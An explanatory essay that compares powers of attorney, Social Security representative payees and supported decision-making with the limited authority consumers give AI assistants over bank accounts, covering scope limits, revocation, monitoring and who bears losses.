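# Giving AI assistants limited authority over personal accounts: lessons from representative payees, powers of attorney and supported decision-making

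## How the law lets one person act for another

An AI assistant is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions for its user, such as logging in to websites, filling in forms, paying bills and buying things. In the autumn of 2026, Meta, OpenAI and Google each offered such assistants to ordinary consumers in the United States, and some of those consumers have given them access to their bank accounts. This raises questions about what the assistant may do there, who will notice if it does something else, and who covers the loss. Courts and legislatures have long dealt with the same questions about human helpers. Three of the resulting arrangements are the limited power of attorney, the representative payee for Social Security benefits, and supported decision-making. In all three, the person being helped often cannot watch the helper closely.

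### Principals, agents and guardians

The underlying legal relation is *agency*, in which one person, the *agent*, agrees to act for another, the *principal*, and under the principal's control. (Technology companies use "agent" more loosely, to describe their software.) Suppose a woman authorizes her brother to sell her car. If he signs a contract with a buyer, the contract binds her. This makes agency useful but also dangerous, because a bad bargain within the brother's authority binds her as firmly as a good one. The acts she has permitted are the *scope* of his authority, and withdrawing that authority is called *revocation*.

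The law guards against the danger by imposing a *fiduciary duty*. This is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for another person and not for oneself. The brother may not secretly keep part of the price, or sell the car to himself for half its value. The buyer has a different worry, because he has only the brother's word or a piece of paper to go on. He is a *relying third party*, someone who must decide whether to accept an act done on another's behalf. In managing someone's money, the relying third party is usually a bank.

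All of this assumes that the person granting authority has *capacity*, the legal ability to make a given decision for oneself. Capacity depends on the decision, so a person may be able to manage a grocery budget but not to judge a mortgage. Under older judge-made law, an agent's authority ended when the principal lost capacity, which is when many principals most need an agent. Families then had to turn to *guardianship*, a court order that gives someone power to decide for an adult found to lack capacity. Guardianship over money matters is often called conservatorship.

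Guardianship can take away rights that a person can still exercise. Whitton (2007), in *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship*, described the continuing dilemma of how to protect people with diminished capacity without doing this. Court supervision of the guardian is supposed to compensate for the lost rights, but Whitton, a law professor who served as Reporter for the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, doubted that it does much where reporting rules are weak and courts lack the money to monitor guardians.

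Lawmakers wanted an alternative to guardianship because of its breadth and, perhaps even more, its cost. The Uniform Probate Code, a model statute offered to the states, first included a power of attorney that outlasts incapacity in 1969. According to Whitton, this was meant as an inexpensive substitute for people whose assets were too modest to justify a trust or a guardianship. Every state now has a statute on powers of attorney.

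### Three narrower arrangements

A *power of attorney* is a document in which a principal gives an agent authority to act. A limited one covers only named matters, such as the sale of one car or payments from one account. A durable one stays in effect if the principal loses capacity, and a document can be both limited and durable. No court has to declare the principal incapable, she can go on running her own affairs, and the agent needs to take over only as much as her condition requires. This informality also means less supervision. Whitton noted that the statutes generally provide for no monitoring by anyone but the principal. Karen Boxx, a legal scholar whom Whitton cites, thought that thorough monitoring would effectively turn a power of attorney into a guardianship and destroy its usefulness.

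A *representative payee* is a person or organization appointed by the Social Security Administration (SSA), the federal body that pays retirement and disability benefits, to receive and spend a beneficiary's payments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration Representative Payees* (2025), about 5.7 million payees managed roughly $81.4 billion for some 7.7 million beneficiaries in fiscal year 2024, and just over half of those beneficiaries were children. SSA presumes that an adult can manage the money unless a court has found the adult legally incompetent or other evidence suggests otherwise. It usually appoints a relative as payee. The payee has authority only over the benefits SSA pays, but has the final say over those. The payee must also meet the beneficiary's needs, save what is left and keep records. Using the benefits for anything other than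 the beneficiary's use and benefit is *misuse*.

In *supported decision-making*, a person chooses a *supporter* to help them understand, make and communicate decisions, but keeps the authority to decide. For example, a supporter might read a phone company's letter aloud to a man with an intellectual disability, work out what each plan would cost him over a year, and tell the company which plan he picked. A supporter has fewer chances to steal than an agent who can write checks for the person, but perhaps just as many chances to influence the person's decisions.

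| | Limited power of attorney | Representative payee | Supported decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the helper | The principal | SSA, which first considers anyone the beneficiary named in advance | The person who wants help |
| Who decides | The agent, within the document's terms; the principal can still act too | The payee | The person |
| What it covers | The matters that the document names | Benefits that SSA pays, and no other money | The decisions on which the person asks for help |
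| Who watches | Usually the principal alone | SSA, through yearly accounts from some payees and periodic site reviews | Mainly the person |
| Who repays a loss | An agent who breached a duty, if someone brings a claim | A payee who misused the benefits | The person bears the cost of a poor choice; a supporter who steals owes the money under ordinary law |

Outside supervision is heaviest where the person had the least say in the appointment. A principal who chose her own agent gets little official help in monitoring him. SSA has to check on payees because it put them in charge of someone else's income, but it exempts large groups of them, including spouses and custodial parents, from the yearly accounting.

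### How an AI assistant gets into an account

Online accounts were built on the assumption that the account holder is the person using them. In *Delegation Rights*, an economic analysis of who should control automated account use, Zhang and Xu (2026) argue that AI assistants challenge this assumption but claim no independent right to act. In their view, an assistant does only what the user could already do by hand, with authority derived from the user's. By their definition, it may therefore never exceed the user's own permissions. This limit protects the website but gives the user little protection, since an assistant could empty the account without exceeding those permissions.

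Suppose a user tells an assistant to pay the electricity and phone bills from one checking account, up to $300 a month. The user is a capable adult who no longer wants to think about either bill.

How the assistant gets into the account determines whether anything besides the user's instruction holds it to two bills and $300. The crudest way is a shared password. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts, and banks aren't happy* reported, citing Axios, that major US banks were detecting assistants they had never vetted inside customers' accounts, often because the customer had handed over a username and password. The banks called this activity unauthorized, but the customers had authorized it, so the dispute is over whether the bank must accept that authorization. Bank of America tells customers that a third party with their password can have the same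 access to their financial information as they do, and that they cannot choose how much to share. If the user with two bills shared a password, only the instruction to the assistant would set the $300 limit.

Some *providers* (the companies that supply and run assistants) have made password sharing less dangerous. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an assistant, Muse, that keeps a person's credentials in secure storage and uses them without seeing them. This should make the password harder to leak, but it doesn't limit what the assistant can reach once it has logged in.

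A user can instead grant permission through the bank. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a service that lets users link accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks. ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts. Under Bank of America's *Full Terms*, a customer can revoke this kind of permission on the bank's website or app, and the permission expires 365 days after the customer last gave it.

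Read-only permission is a real improvement over sharing a password because the limit no longer depends on the assistant's obedience. The assistant could see last month's payment to the phone company and warn that the next one will overdraw the account, but it could not pay the bill. Citi refuses to let outside assistants log in or carry out transactions but still allows some read-only sharing, according to Albu (2026), *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Permissions outside banking can be more specific. Muse's users, for instance, choose whether it may only read their email or also send it.

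The remaining route is a payment credential that the assistant can use in place of the user's card. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that lets an assistant pay without access to the card details and requires a security check for every purchase. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items, sees the total, selects a card and approves with something like a face or fingerprint scan. Muse can pay through Link, a wallet built by the payments company Stripe that generates a card number that works once.

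Google's Gemini checks out through Google Pay, and users can set a hard spending cap beforehand, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). Among these products, that cap is the closest equivalent to the $300 limit. But a cap alone does not control who gets the money, so $290 sent to the wrong company would still be within a $300 cap.

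These routes are not exclusive, and the big consumer products combine them. Gemini's task mode, announced as free in six countries (Woodward, *Put Gemini to work for you*, 2026), can use passwords and cards the user has already stored with Google. It can also sign in to websites when asked (Technopolis News, *Google widens Gemini Tasks access on its new Hydrogen model*, 2026). Muse came out on September 8, 2026, and by the end of that month OpenAI had released its rival "dots", always-on assistants that were the first to get the ChatGPT wallet (PYMNTS, *OpenAI's Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked*, 2026).

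Most of the advertised features for handling bills stop short of paying them unattended. After a surprise $389 electricity bill, Gemini went through past statements and traced the problem to a heat pump that switched on at peak prices. Muse offers to get a bill lowered and keeps working after the user closes the app. Grok Bot phones companies to negotiate, and PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) pointed out that its users are legally responsible for the calls. This limit on paying bills will probably change before long. Steele reported that OpenAI wants its assistants to have more control over purchases in time.

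### A capable user and a helper that is not a person

Most people who use AI assistants have the capacity to make their own decisions. They choose an assistant themselves, for convenience, rather than having a court or agency appoint one, and they can stop using it at any time. Representative payees exist because some beneficiaries cannot make their own judgments, so applying the Social Security Administration's payee rules unchanged to AI assistants would treat competent adults as wards. Powers of attorney fit more easily because, as Whitton observed, people sign them for convenience as well as out of fear of incapacity.

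Legal capacity also works against the user, because a competent adult who chose to give an assistant access is poorly placed to complain about it later. *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the bank has warned customers they could bear responsibility for the consequences of voluntarily giving an assistant access, subject to consumer protection law.

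The other difference is that the assistant is not a legal person. It owns nothing, so it cannot repay anything, and nobody can sue it. According to the Congressional Research Service, a payee who misuses benefits must pay them back and, if convicted, may face a fine or prison, but neither prospect can deter software. The last row of the table applies to helpers that are people or organizations. When the helper is an AI assistant, the user, the provider, or the bank or shop that accepted the payment has to bear the loss.

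In both the human and the software cases, the principal cannot check every act. Whitton held that any method of managing an incapacitated person's property should make up for that person's lost ability to monitor. A busy user still has that ability but may use it about as rarely as someone who has lost it. Muse checks with its user before a purchase and keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do, but a user who studied every request and entry would take back much of the work. Meta has also put a second program, the Sentinel, on the same machine, and it must approve anything Muse does that reaches the internet. Most powers of attorney have no second monitor of this kind. The Sentinel is less independent than SSA, however, because Meta built both programs, while SSA does not employ the relatives whose accounts it reviews.

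## Power of attorney law on limits, revocation and acceptance

The limited power of attorney is the closest of the three arrangements to what a capable user does when she lets an AI assistant pay her bills. American lawyers have also worked out in some detail what such a grant covers and who bears the loss when something goes wrong.

The main text on powers of attorney is the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006). It comes from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), a body of state-appointed lawyers who draft statutes that each state may enact, change or ignore. Thirteen states had adopted the Act by 2013, according to testimony before the Hawaii State Legislature (2014). By October 2023, 30 states had a process of this kind, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act; Create* (2023), which analyzes a bill to add Michigan to them.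 The District of Columbia has also adopted the Act, the National Notary Association reports. California still uses a form from an older uniform statute.

Judge-made agency law fills the gaps in the Act. The standard summary of that law, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has *actual authority* to take an action when he reasonably believes, based on the principal's words or conduct, that she wants him to take it. He has *apparent authority* when something she said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that he may act for her.

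Suppose the woman selling her car tells her brother to take no less than $8,000, but tells the buyer only that her brother is handling the sale. The brother accepts $7,000. He had no actual authority to accept that price, but the buyer can probably hold her to the deal because she gave the buyer no reason to suspect a minimum. She would have to recover the $1,000 from her brother. When a principal tells only her agent about a limit, she can bring a claim against the agent for exceeding it, but she often can't enforce the limit against the outsider.

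### Authority by subject

The Act includes an optional form that lists 13 subjects, such as real property, taxes, and "banks and other financial institutions". The principal initials the ones she wants to include, or a single line that covers them all. The Act defines each subject at length, so initialing the line for banks lets her agent withdraw money, open and close accounts, enter her safe deposit box, apply for credit cards, and borrow against her belongings. Unless she says otherwise, the agent also gets supporting powers over that subject, such as signing contracts, settling claims and reading her mail. If two subjects overlap, the broader grant applies.

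Whitton explained that the drafters chose this breadth because a family may still need a guardianship if the agent's authority is too narrow, but that broader authority gives a dishonest agent more to abuse. The Act therefore gives general grants broad scope for ordinary business but excludes a short list of dangerous acts from them.

Under Section 201, an agent needs express permission in the document to make gifts, create or change a trust, change who inherits a joint account, or change who receives a life insurance payout or retirement account. The same applies to delegating the job, waiving the principal's rights to a survivor's pension, and exercising powers the principal holds as someone else's fiduciary. An optional item in the section covers refusing property on the principal's behalf. To grant any of these powers on the form, the principal must initial each one separately, below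 a printed warning.

NCCUSL singled out these acts because they put at risk the principal's property and her plans for it after death. An agent who changes the beneficiary of her life insurance can cut out a child with one signature, and the family may learn of it only when she dies. By contrast, she may notice an overpaid electric bill on her next statement. The 1988 form that the Act replaced had allowed agents with insurance authority to name beneficiaries, and the drafters removed that power.

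Unless the document says otherwise, an agent with express permission to make gifts may give each recipient no more than the annual federal gift tax exclusion, or twice that if the principal's spouse consents to share the gift. An agent who is not the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant may not use any of the listed powers to benefit himself or his dependents without further permission.

Before such statutes, the meaning of an ambiguous grant depended heavily on the court. Judges generally read powers of attorney strictly, allowing only what the principal had granted and what the agent needed to carry it out. But in tax cases Whitton described, courts relied on the surrounding facts to find an implied power to make gifts, though the Internal Revenue Service had argued that the agent had none. Under the Act, a document that lets an agent do everything the principal could do does not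 let him give her money away. It does let him take out a loan in her name, which a principal who only wanted help with her bills might not expect.

### The $300 instruction as a limited power

Written as a limited power of attorney, with invented company names, the previous section's instruction to pay two bills might read:

> I authorize my agent to pay the monthly bills for electricity and telephone service at my home, and to do nothing else. My agent may pay only Valley Electric and Northline Telephone, only from my checking account ending in 4417, and only the full amount billed, up to $300 for both companies together in any calendar month. My agent may read those bills and the statements for that account, and must send me a list of payments on the first of each month. This authority ends on December 31, 2027, or earlier if I revoke it or become incapacitated.

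| Phrase | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| "electricity and telephone service at my home" | A relative's phone bill, or a new handset charged to the same account |
| "only Valley Electric and Northline Telephone" | A $290 payment to the wrong company, and a switch to a cheaper supplier |
| "only from my checking account ending in 4417" | Savings, credit cards, and a loan to cover a shortfall |
| "only the full amount billed" | Advance payments, part payments and optional extras |
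| "$300 for both companies together in any calendar month" | A $200 bill and a $150 bill in the same month, though each is under $300 |
| "may read those bills and the statements for that account" | Looking through other accounts, or changing a password or address |
| "ends on December 31, 2027" | Payments in 2028, even if the user has forgotten about the arrangement |

Some of these phrases override the Act's default rules. Under the Act, a power of attorney does not expire merely because time has passed, so without an end date it would last until the user revoked it or died, or until some other event in the statute ended it. It also survives her incapacity unless it expressly provides otherwise. The clause doesn't need to ban delegation, because the agent already can't delegate unless the power of attorney allows it. The clause also avoids the phrase "general authority with respect to banks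 and other financial institutions", which would bring in the whole statutory definition, including loans, that the rest of the clause would then have to narrow.

However, a precise limit can block a payment the user would want made. If a cold month brings a $389 electricity bill, the agent has no authority to pay it, or even to pay $300 towards it. A human agent would phone the user and ask. If he could not reach her, the bill would go unpaid and she might owe a late fee. She could avoid this by authorizing "reasonable household bills", but then she would be relying on the agent's judgment about what is reasonable.

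Whitton noted a warning from another lawyer, Richard Vincent, that even a clear ban on gifts cannot prevent an abusive agent from taking the principal's property. An agent who can sign checks on account 4417 can still sign one for $3,000. The ban makes that check a breach, but this matters mainly once someone notices it.

The Act also defines an agent as a "person", meaning a human being, a company or another legal entity. The user could name her brother or perhaps a provider in this clause. Whether software itself can be an agent is a separate legal dispute.

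### Duties, and who checks on the agent

An agent who accepts the job takes on some duties that the document cannot remove. He must act in good faith, which the Act defines as honesty in fact, and stay within the scope of the grant. He must also do what he knows the principal reasonably expects, and act in her best interest where he does not know. NCCUSL put her known wishes first because this better protects her right to run her own life. If she has always paid the phone bill the day it arrives, her agent should too, even if waiting would earn her a little interest.

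Unless the document says otherwise, the agent must also be loyal, avoid conflicts of interest that would impair his judgment, use the care and competence that agents ordinarily use in similar circumstances, and keep a record of every receipt, payment and transaction. If the principal chose him because he claimed special expertise, a court must consider that expertise when it judges his work.

The Act's duty of loyalty is looser than the traditional one, which required an agent to act solely for the principal's benefit. Under the Act, an agent who carefully serves the principal's best interest is not liable merely because the agent also benefits. Whitton reported that 63% of lawyers surveyed before the drafting wanted to hold agents to the same standard as trustees, yet 84% also wanted a clause protecting agents who happen to benefit. The drafters were thinking of relatives, who often own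 property jointly with the principal or expect to inherit from her. The exception would be much harder to justify for a company that earned a commission for steering customers to one phone plan, but the Act does not limit it to families.

A principal can also include a clause in the power of attorney that excuses her agent from liability. The clause does not cover dishonesty, improper motives or reckless indifference to her interests, and it has no effect if the agent abused her trust to get it included. NCCUSL thought such clauses should be the exception, useful mainly where quarrelsome relatives might otherwise sue an honest agent.

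A principal can waive some of an agent's duties, including record-keeping, but a Michigan bill would have made record-keeping mandatory. According to the Michigan Legislature, the bill would also have required an agent under a durable power to sign an acknowledgment of duties before acting, but an agent who failed to sign would still have had full authority.

An agent must show the records to the principal, her guardian or a government agency responsible for protecting her if they ask, but to anyone else only if a court orders it. After a request, he has 30 days to comply or explain why he needs up to 30 more. NCCUSL kept the list of people who can ask short because a capable adult should control who learns about her finances.

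The list of people who may ask a court to review the agent's conduct is much longer. Section 116 includes the principal's spouse, parents, descendants and likely heirs, her caregiver, anyone else who shows sufficient interest in her welfare, and a bank asked to accept the power. If the principal still has the capacity to revoke the power, she can have the case dismissed. NCCUSL acknowledged that for an incapacitated principal this review may often be the only way to detect and stop abuse. It depends on somebody being close enough to suspect abuse, and Whitton noted that victims of financial abuse are often isolated.

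The Act adds no routine monitoring, and few states had any when Whitton wrote in 2007. North Carolina required the agent of an incapacitated principal to register the power and file yearly accounts with a court, but the principal could waive the accounts in advance. Arkansas required court approval of the power and capped the property it could cover at $20,000, not counting the home.

A principal can appoint a second agent as a check on the first, but unless the document says otherwise, each can act alone, so the second agent is also another person who can empty the account. The principal can instead require both agents to agree on each act. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL) advised against this in most cases because it makes the power harder to use, and banks may want proof that both agents consented. A co-agent has no general duty to monitor the other,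 but one who actually knows of a breach must tell the principal, and one who fails to do so must pay for the loss a warning would have prevented.

Whitton saw a similar problem with naming an outside monitor, because most people struggle to find one trustworthy person, and if they had a second, they would probably have made that person the agent. Software may ease this shortage, since a provider can add a second program as a monitor, such as Meta's Sentinel, but that program would not be independent of the provider.

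### Revocation and repayment

A principal who has capacity can revoke an agent's authority at any time. But the revocation does not take effect against an agent or third party who acts in good faith without actual knowledge of it. Suppose a principal emails her brother, who is her agent, on Monday to say he may no longer pay her bills. If he has not read the email when he pays the phone company on Tuesday, the payment still binds her.

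Suppose he has read it and withdraws $2,000 for himself on Wednesday. He has no actual authority, but the bank still has the document on file and nobody has told it that his authority ended. NCCUSL's comments cite the *Restatement* for the rule that ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end his apparent authority. If the principal signed the document before a notary, the Act protects the bank, and she has to seek the money from her brother.

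A bank or other organization with employees is judged by what the employee handling the transaction knows. A letter to the head office may therefore fail to protect the principal if the teller who serves her brother has not heard about it. Signing a new power of attorney does not cancel an old one unless the new document expressly says so. The drafters wanted to prevent accidental cancellations, for example when a principal appoints someone to close one house sale and unintentionally dismisses the daughter who manages everything else. But a principal who has forgotten an old power may have two agents without realizing it.

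The law makes these rules depend on knowledge because a paper document keeps looking valid after the principal has changed her mind. Digital permissions can avoid this problem. When a customer withdraws an app's access through her bank, the bank can refuse the app's next request even if the app has not been notified. This works only where the bank controls the permission, so a user who shared her password has to change it. A payment already under way may still go through.

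An agent who violates the Act must restore the principal's property to the value it would have had without the violation, and repay any of the principal's money spent on the agent's own lawyers. If the brother took $2,000 from the principal's account and then spent $1,500 of her money on lawyers to defend himself, he would owe $3,500. He would owe nothing for an investment that fell in value unless he had breached a duty. The Act leaves other civil and criminal remedies in place.

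This remedy has little practical value for small losses. Few people would hire a lawyer over $290 sent to the wrong phone company, and section 117, which sets out what the agent owes, does not provide for the principal's own legal fees. Even a principal who wins can collect only what the agent is able to pay.

### Why banks turned agents away

Banks also often refused to deal with principals' agents at all. In a national survey of lawyers by the drafters' advisers, 63% reported occasional difficulty in getting others to accept a power of attorney and 17% reported frequent difficulty, according to Whitton. If the principal was still competent, having her sign the bank's own form was quicker than arguing. If she was not, lawyers generally found it quicker to seek a guardianship, which the power of attorney was meant to avoid, than to sue.

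*Estate of Davis v. Citicorp Savings* showed why a bank had reason to be cautious about accepting a power of attorney. A nephew used a forged power of attorney to withdraw all the assets his aunt, Mrs. Davis, held at Citibank. The bank relied on an Illinois statute that protected anyone who accepted a power in good faith. It lost in 1994, when the appeals court held that the statute applied only where a real agency existed, and that a forgery created none. Illinois later amended the statute to protect people who rely on a document that merely purports to create an agency.

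Whitton found very few court decisions about refusals to accept a power of attorney. Banks therefore rarely faced a lawsuit for refusing one, but they risked having to replace a customer's savings if they accepted it.

Under section 119 of the Act, anyone who accepts a power of attorney in good faith may treat it as genuine and the agent as acting properly if it appears to carry a notary's certificate, unless they actually know otherwise. They need not investigate, but if they have doubts, they can ask the agent to certify facts under penalty of perjury or ask for a lawyer's opinion. NCCUSL acknowledged that this rule places the risk of an invalid power on the principal, but defended it because a power that nobody accepts is useless as an alternative to guardianship.

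Under Section 120, a bank has seven business days to accept the document or ask for one of these assurances, and five more to accept after receiving it. The bank may not insist on its own form. If it refuses without a permitted reason, a court can order it to accept the document and pay the legal costs of the case. States can apply this rule to all notarized powers or only to those on an official form. Some states had gone further on their own. Whitton listed a $1,000 penalty in Alaska and triple damages in Indiana.

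The permitted reasons for refusing a power of attorney include knowing that it has ended and believing in good faith that the agent lacks authority. A bank may also refuse a valid power if it reports, or knows that someone else has reported, a good-faith belief that the agent may be abusing the principal. This lets tellers act on suspicion without requiring them to investigate every agent. Whitton thought such a refusal might be the only effective way to stop an agent who has authority for a transaction but is carrying it out for the wrong reasons.

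These rules give little help to a user whose bank has locked out her AI assistant. Section 120 covers only powers of attorney with a notary's certificate, so it does not cover a shared password. Even if she had the right document, the bank could rely on other banking law, which overrides the Act where the two conflict. The paperwork is becoming easier, though. In May 2026 Utah became the seventh state to allow people to sign and notarize documents such as powers of attorney electronically, according to the National Law Review, and a similar law took effect in Minnesota that August.

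### Trustworthy agents and public registers

Whitton argues mainly that a power of attorney protects the principal only to the extent that her agent is trustworthy. She observes that abuse is hard to catch because the agent usually has actual authority for the harmful transaction. In one of her examples, a mother authorizes her son to make gifts, expecting him to keep giving equal amounts to all the grandchildren. Once she can no longer follow what he is doing, he favors his own children. Each gift is within his authority, so only someone who knew what she expected would see anything wrong.

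Carolyn Dessin, a law professor, proposed that agents register with a court, file regular accounts once the principal became incapacitated, and file a final account after the principal's death. Whitton objected that a court could not judge the accounts without a full inventory of the principal's property, which would cost money and invade the principal's privacy. Somebody would also have to establish that the principal was incapacitated, often through the court proceeding she had hoped to avoid. And an abusive agent could fail to register if nobody close to the principal was there to complain.

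England and Wales require registration earlier. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a lasting power of attorney, their equivalent of a durable one, has no effect until the Office of the Public Guardian, a government body, registers it. Someone independent must first certify that the person granting the power understands it and that nobody has used fraud or undue pressure to obtain it. The Public Guardian also investigates complaints about the people who hold these powers, and a specialist court can demand accounts from them or remove them. An ordinary power, which ends if the person loses capacity, needs no registration, so a capable user there could grant the bill-paying authority above without involving any official.

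This system avoids several of Whitton's objections. Registration requires neither an inventory nor a finding of incapacity, and an agent who skips it has no valid document to show a bank. It might well have stopped a forger like Mrs. Davis's nephew. It would do much less about the son with the unequal gifts, because officials check how the power was created and do not routinely read the bank statements afterwards. Families also have to pay a fee and accept some delay, even when their agent is honest.

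The American drafters chose ease of use. NCCUSL presented the Act as a bargain in which banks must accept agents but need not investigate them. The Act protects the principal by requiring express permission for dangerous acts, imposing duties on the agent, and allowing a long list of people to go to court. Whitton, who helped draft the Act, defended this balance but did not claim it would stop a determined thief. She argued that lawmakers should first learn how common abuse is and whether a reform would reduce it. Two other lawyers she quoted, David English and Kimberly Wolff, warned that if powers of attorney became too burdensome, people would turn to other arrangements that might be easier to abuse.

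Power of attorney law relies on a capable adult's ability to recognize a trustworthy agent. Whitton advised principals to give the agent authority at once, while they can still watch how he uses it, rather than wait until they are incapacitated. In the survey, 61% of lawyers said their clients preferred this too. A user can test an AI assistant the same way by starting with one small bill. But the assistant's record is weaker evidence of how it will act than the record of a brother who has paid the phone bill honestly for ten years, because the assistant's provider can replace the underlying model overnight.

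## Social Security's rules for representative payees

Starting an agent with one small bill works only if the principal can tell whether the agent paid it. Many beneficiaries with payees cannot, so SSA chooses the payee, monitors the payee afterwards, and sometimes repays the beneficiary money the payee has taken.

The main statute is section 205(j) of the Social Security Act (42 U.S.C. 405(j)), which appears in the Social Security Administration's *Evidence, Procedure, and Certification for Payment*. SSA's regulations give the details, with one set for Social Security and a nearly identical set for Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which goes to older and disabled people with little money. The SSI set is in *Representative Payment* (1982), part of the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), with amendments up to August 2026.

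The Social Security Administration's *Annual Statistical Supplement, 2026* counts 4,601,291 Social Security beneficiaries with a payee, or 6.5% of the total, excluding Supplemental Security Income (SSI). Among adult beneficiaries, 2.0% had a payee, and the share was no higher among retired workers aged 85 or older. Among disabled workers under 35, it was 34.3%. Across Social Security and SSI, family members served over 85% of beneficiaries with payees in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Organizations made up less than 1% of payees but served about 10% of these beneficiaries.

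### How SSA appoints a payee

SSA presumes that an adult can manage her own benefits. Unless a court has found her legally incompetent, SSA needs other evidence to override that presumption. It considers medical evidence, such as a doctor's report of a recent examination, and statements from relatives, friends and others who know her.

The test for whether a beneficiary needs a payee is whether they can manage the payments or direct someone else to manage them. A man who cannot hold a pen but can tell his sister which bills to pay should therefore not need one.

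Before SSA appoints a payee, it must send the beneficiary a written notice naming the person it has chosen. She can review the evidence, add her own, and appeal both the finding that she needs a payee and the choice of payee, eventually in court. If the notice came by mail and she objects within 10 days, SSA doesn't appoint the payee until it has ruled on her objection.

SSA normally pays a beneficiary directly while it looks for a payee. It can withhold the money, usually for no more than a month, if direct payment would cause the beneficiary "substantial harm". This means a serious physical or mental injury that outweighs the effect of having no income for basic needs. The eCFR gives the example of Mr. Y, who has several mental impairments and may not spend his benefits wisely. SSA must still pay him directly, because unwise spending alone does not meet that standard.

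SSA investigates everyone who applies to be a payee. It interviews the applicant face to face where practicable, verifies his identity and Social Security number, and runs a criminal background check. It also asks the beneficiary's custodian, or someone else with an interest in her, whether the applicant cares about her. SSA keeps a central file of payees it has removed since 1991 for misusing benefits, and it repeats the background check on individual payees at least every five years.

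SSA bars anyone from serving as a payee who has a payee themselves or has been convicted under the Social Security Act's criminal provisions. It also bars people convicted of any of 12 kinds of felony, including identity theft, forgery and kidnapping, although such a conviction does not automatically exclude a parent or spouse who has custody of the beneficiary. A payee who has misused benefits can serve again only in exceptional cases, and SSA must then evaluate them at least every three months until it is satisfied that they pose no risk.

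Creditors are generally barred too, because they have a reason to pay themselves first. The regulations define a creditor as someone who provides the beneficiary with goods or services for payment. In one example, Sharon rents a room to Ron at a reasonable rate and has long helped him with his other bills. Ron has nobody else, so SSA may appoint her. In another, a landlord applies only to make sure she gets her rent and plans to give Ron whatever is left, so SSA would turn her down. An AI provider that charges its user a subscription would also meet the definition of a creditor.

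For most adults, the Social Security Administration (SSA) prefers as payee a guardian, spouse or other relative who has custody of the beneficiary or shows strong concern for her. Friends come next, then public or nonprofit institutions that have custody of her, and then licensed for-profit ones. SSA can depart from this order. For disabled people with a drug or alcohol condition, the order starts with nonprofit agencies and ends with family members. SSA's *Rescission of Obsolete Regulations Addressing Drug Addiction and Alcoholism* (2026) removed outdated provisions but kept that order.

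A beneficiary can also name possible payees while she is still capable, which is called *advance designation*. She may list up to three people in order of preference, and SSA appoints the first who is willing, able and suitable. She can change or withdraw the list while she remains capable. She may not list an organization, though SSA can appoint one.

The Congressional Research Service notes that a power of attorney does not automatically make the agent a payee or show that the beneficiary is incapable. Under the statute, SSA may pay only the beneficiary or a payee it has investigated, so the agent has to apply like anyone else. Even a court-appointed guardian becomes payee only if that best serves the beneficiary, according to staff instructions from the Social Security Administration (2023). If SSA pays the beneficiary directly, an agent with authority over her bank account can still spend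 the money, but power of attorney law governs how he uses it.

### Limiting the payee by purpose

The staff instructions compare a payee to a trustee who must use his own discretion in spending a trust's money. The regulations guide that discretion by saying that the payee should first meet the beneficiary's current needs, which include food, shelter, clothing, medical care and personal comfort items. The Social Security Administration's *Use of benefit payments* gives the example of a son who receives $400 a month for his elderly mother. He spends $200 on rent and utilities, $60 on food, $55 on a coat, $25 on medical care and $30 on miscellaneous items, and saves $30. The agency considers all of this proper.

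If a Social Security beneficiary's current needs are met, her payee may use some of the money to support her legal dependents. He may pay debts she had before his appointment only if her current and reasonably foreseeable needs are covered, and nobody can force him to use the benefits for those debts. In one of the SSI examples, a man receives $208 a month for his disabled brother, who needs about $180 of it to live on and will soon need shoes and a coat. A doctor sends a $175 bill for treating the brother before the payments began. The payee decides not to pay it, and SSA considers that decision proper.

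The preferred places for leftover money are US savings bonds and insured accounts that pay interest.

These rules set a *purpose limit*. The payee may spend the money on anything that serves the beneficiary, subject to these priorities, and on nothing else. The bill-paying clause in the previous section was a list of permitted acts. The two kinds of limit give different results for the same payments:

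| Payment | Under the $300 clause | Under the payee rules |
|---|---|---|
| A $389 electricity bill for her home | Forbidden, because it is over the cap | Allowed, as a current need |
| A $55 winter coat for her | Forbidden | Allowed |
| $120 to Valley Electric for the helper's own apartment | Forbidden, though the company and amount look right | Misuse |
| A doctor's bill from before the appointment | Forbidden | Allowed only if her current and foreseeable needs are covered |
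| Moving leftover money into savings | Forbidden | Required |

A purpose limit lets the payee deal with a cold month or a worn-out coat without asking anyone, but it is much harder to enforce at the moment of payment than a list of approved companies and amounts. A bank's computer can check a payment against the list, but it cannot tell from a $55 charge at a clothing store whether a son serving as payee bought the coat for his mother or for himself. Unlike a list, a purpose limit therefore depends on someone reviewing records afterwards.

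SSA does list the permitted uses for one kind of money. When it owes a disabled child a large amount of past SSI benefits, the payee may have to put the money in a *dedicated account*. The payee may spend it on medical treatment, education and job training, on impairment-related needs such as special equipment, therapy or changes to the home, and on other impairment-related items that SSA finds appropriate. An ordinary winter coat would be a proper use of the child's monthly benefit but generally not of this account. A payee who knowingly breaks these rules owes SSA the full amount misspent, even if they spent it on the child.

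Most payees must also keep the benefits separate from their own money, in an account whose title shows that the beneficiary owns it. This makes each payment easier to trace. Spouses, parents and stepparents who live with the beneficiary are exempt, and SSA can exempt state and local government agencies. An institution that serves many people can keep their benefits in one shared account if its records show each person's share.

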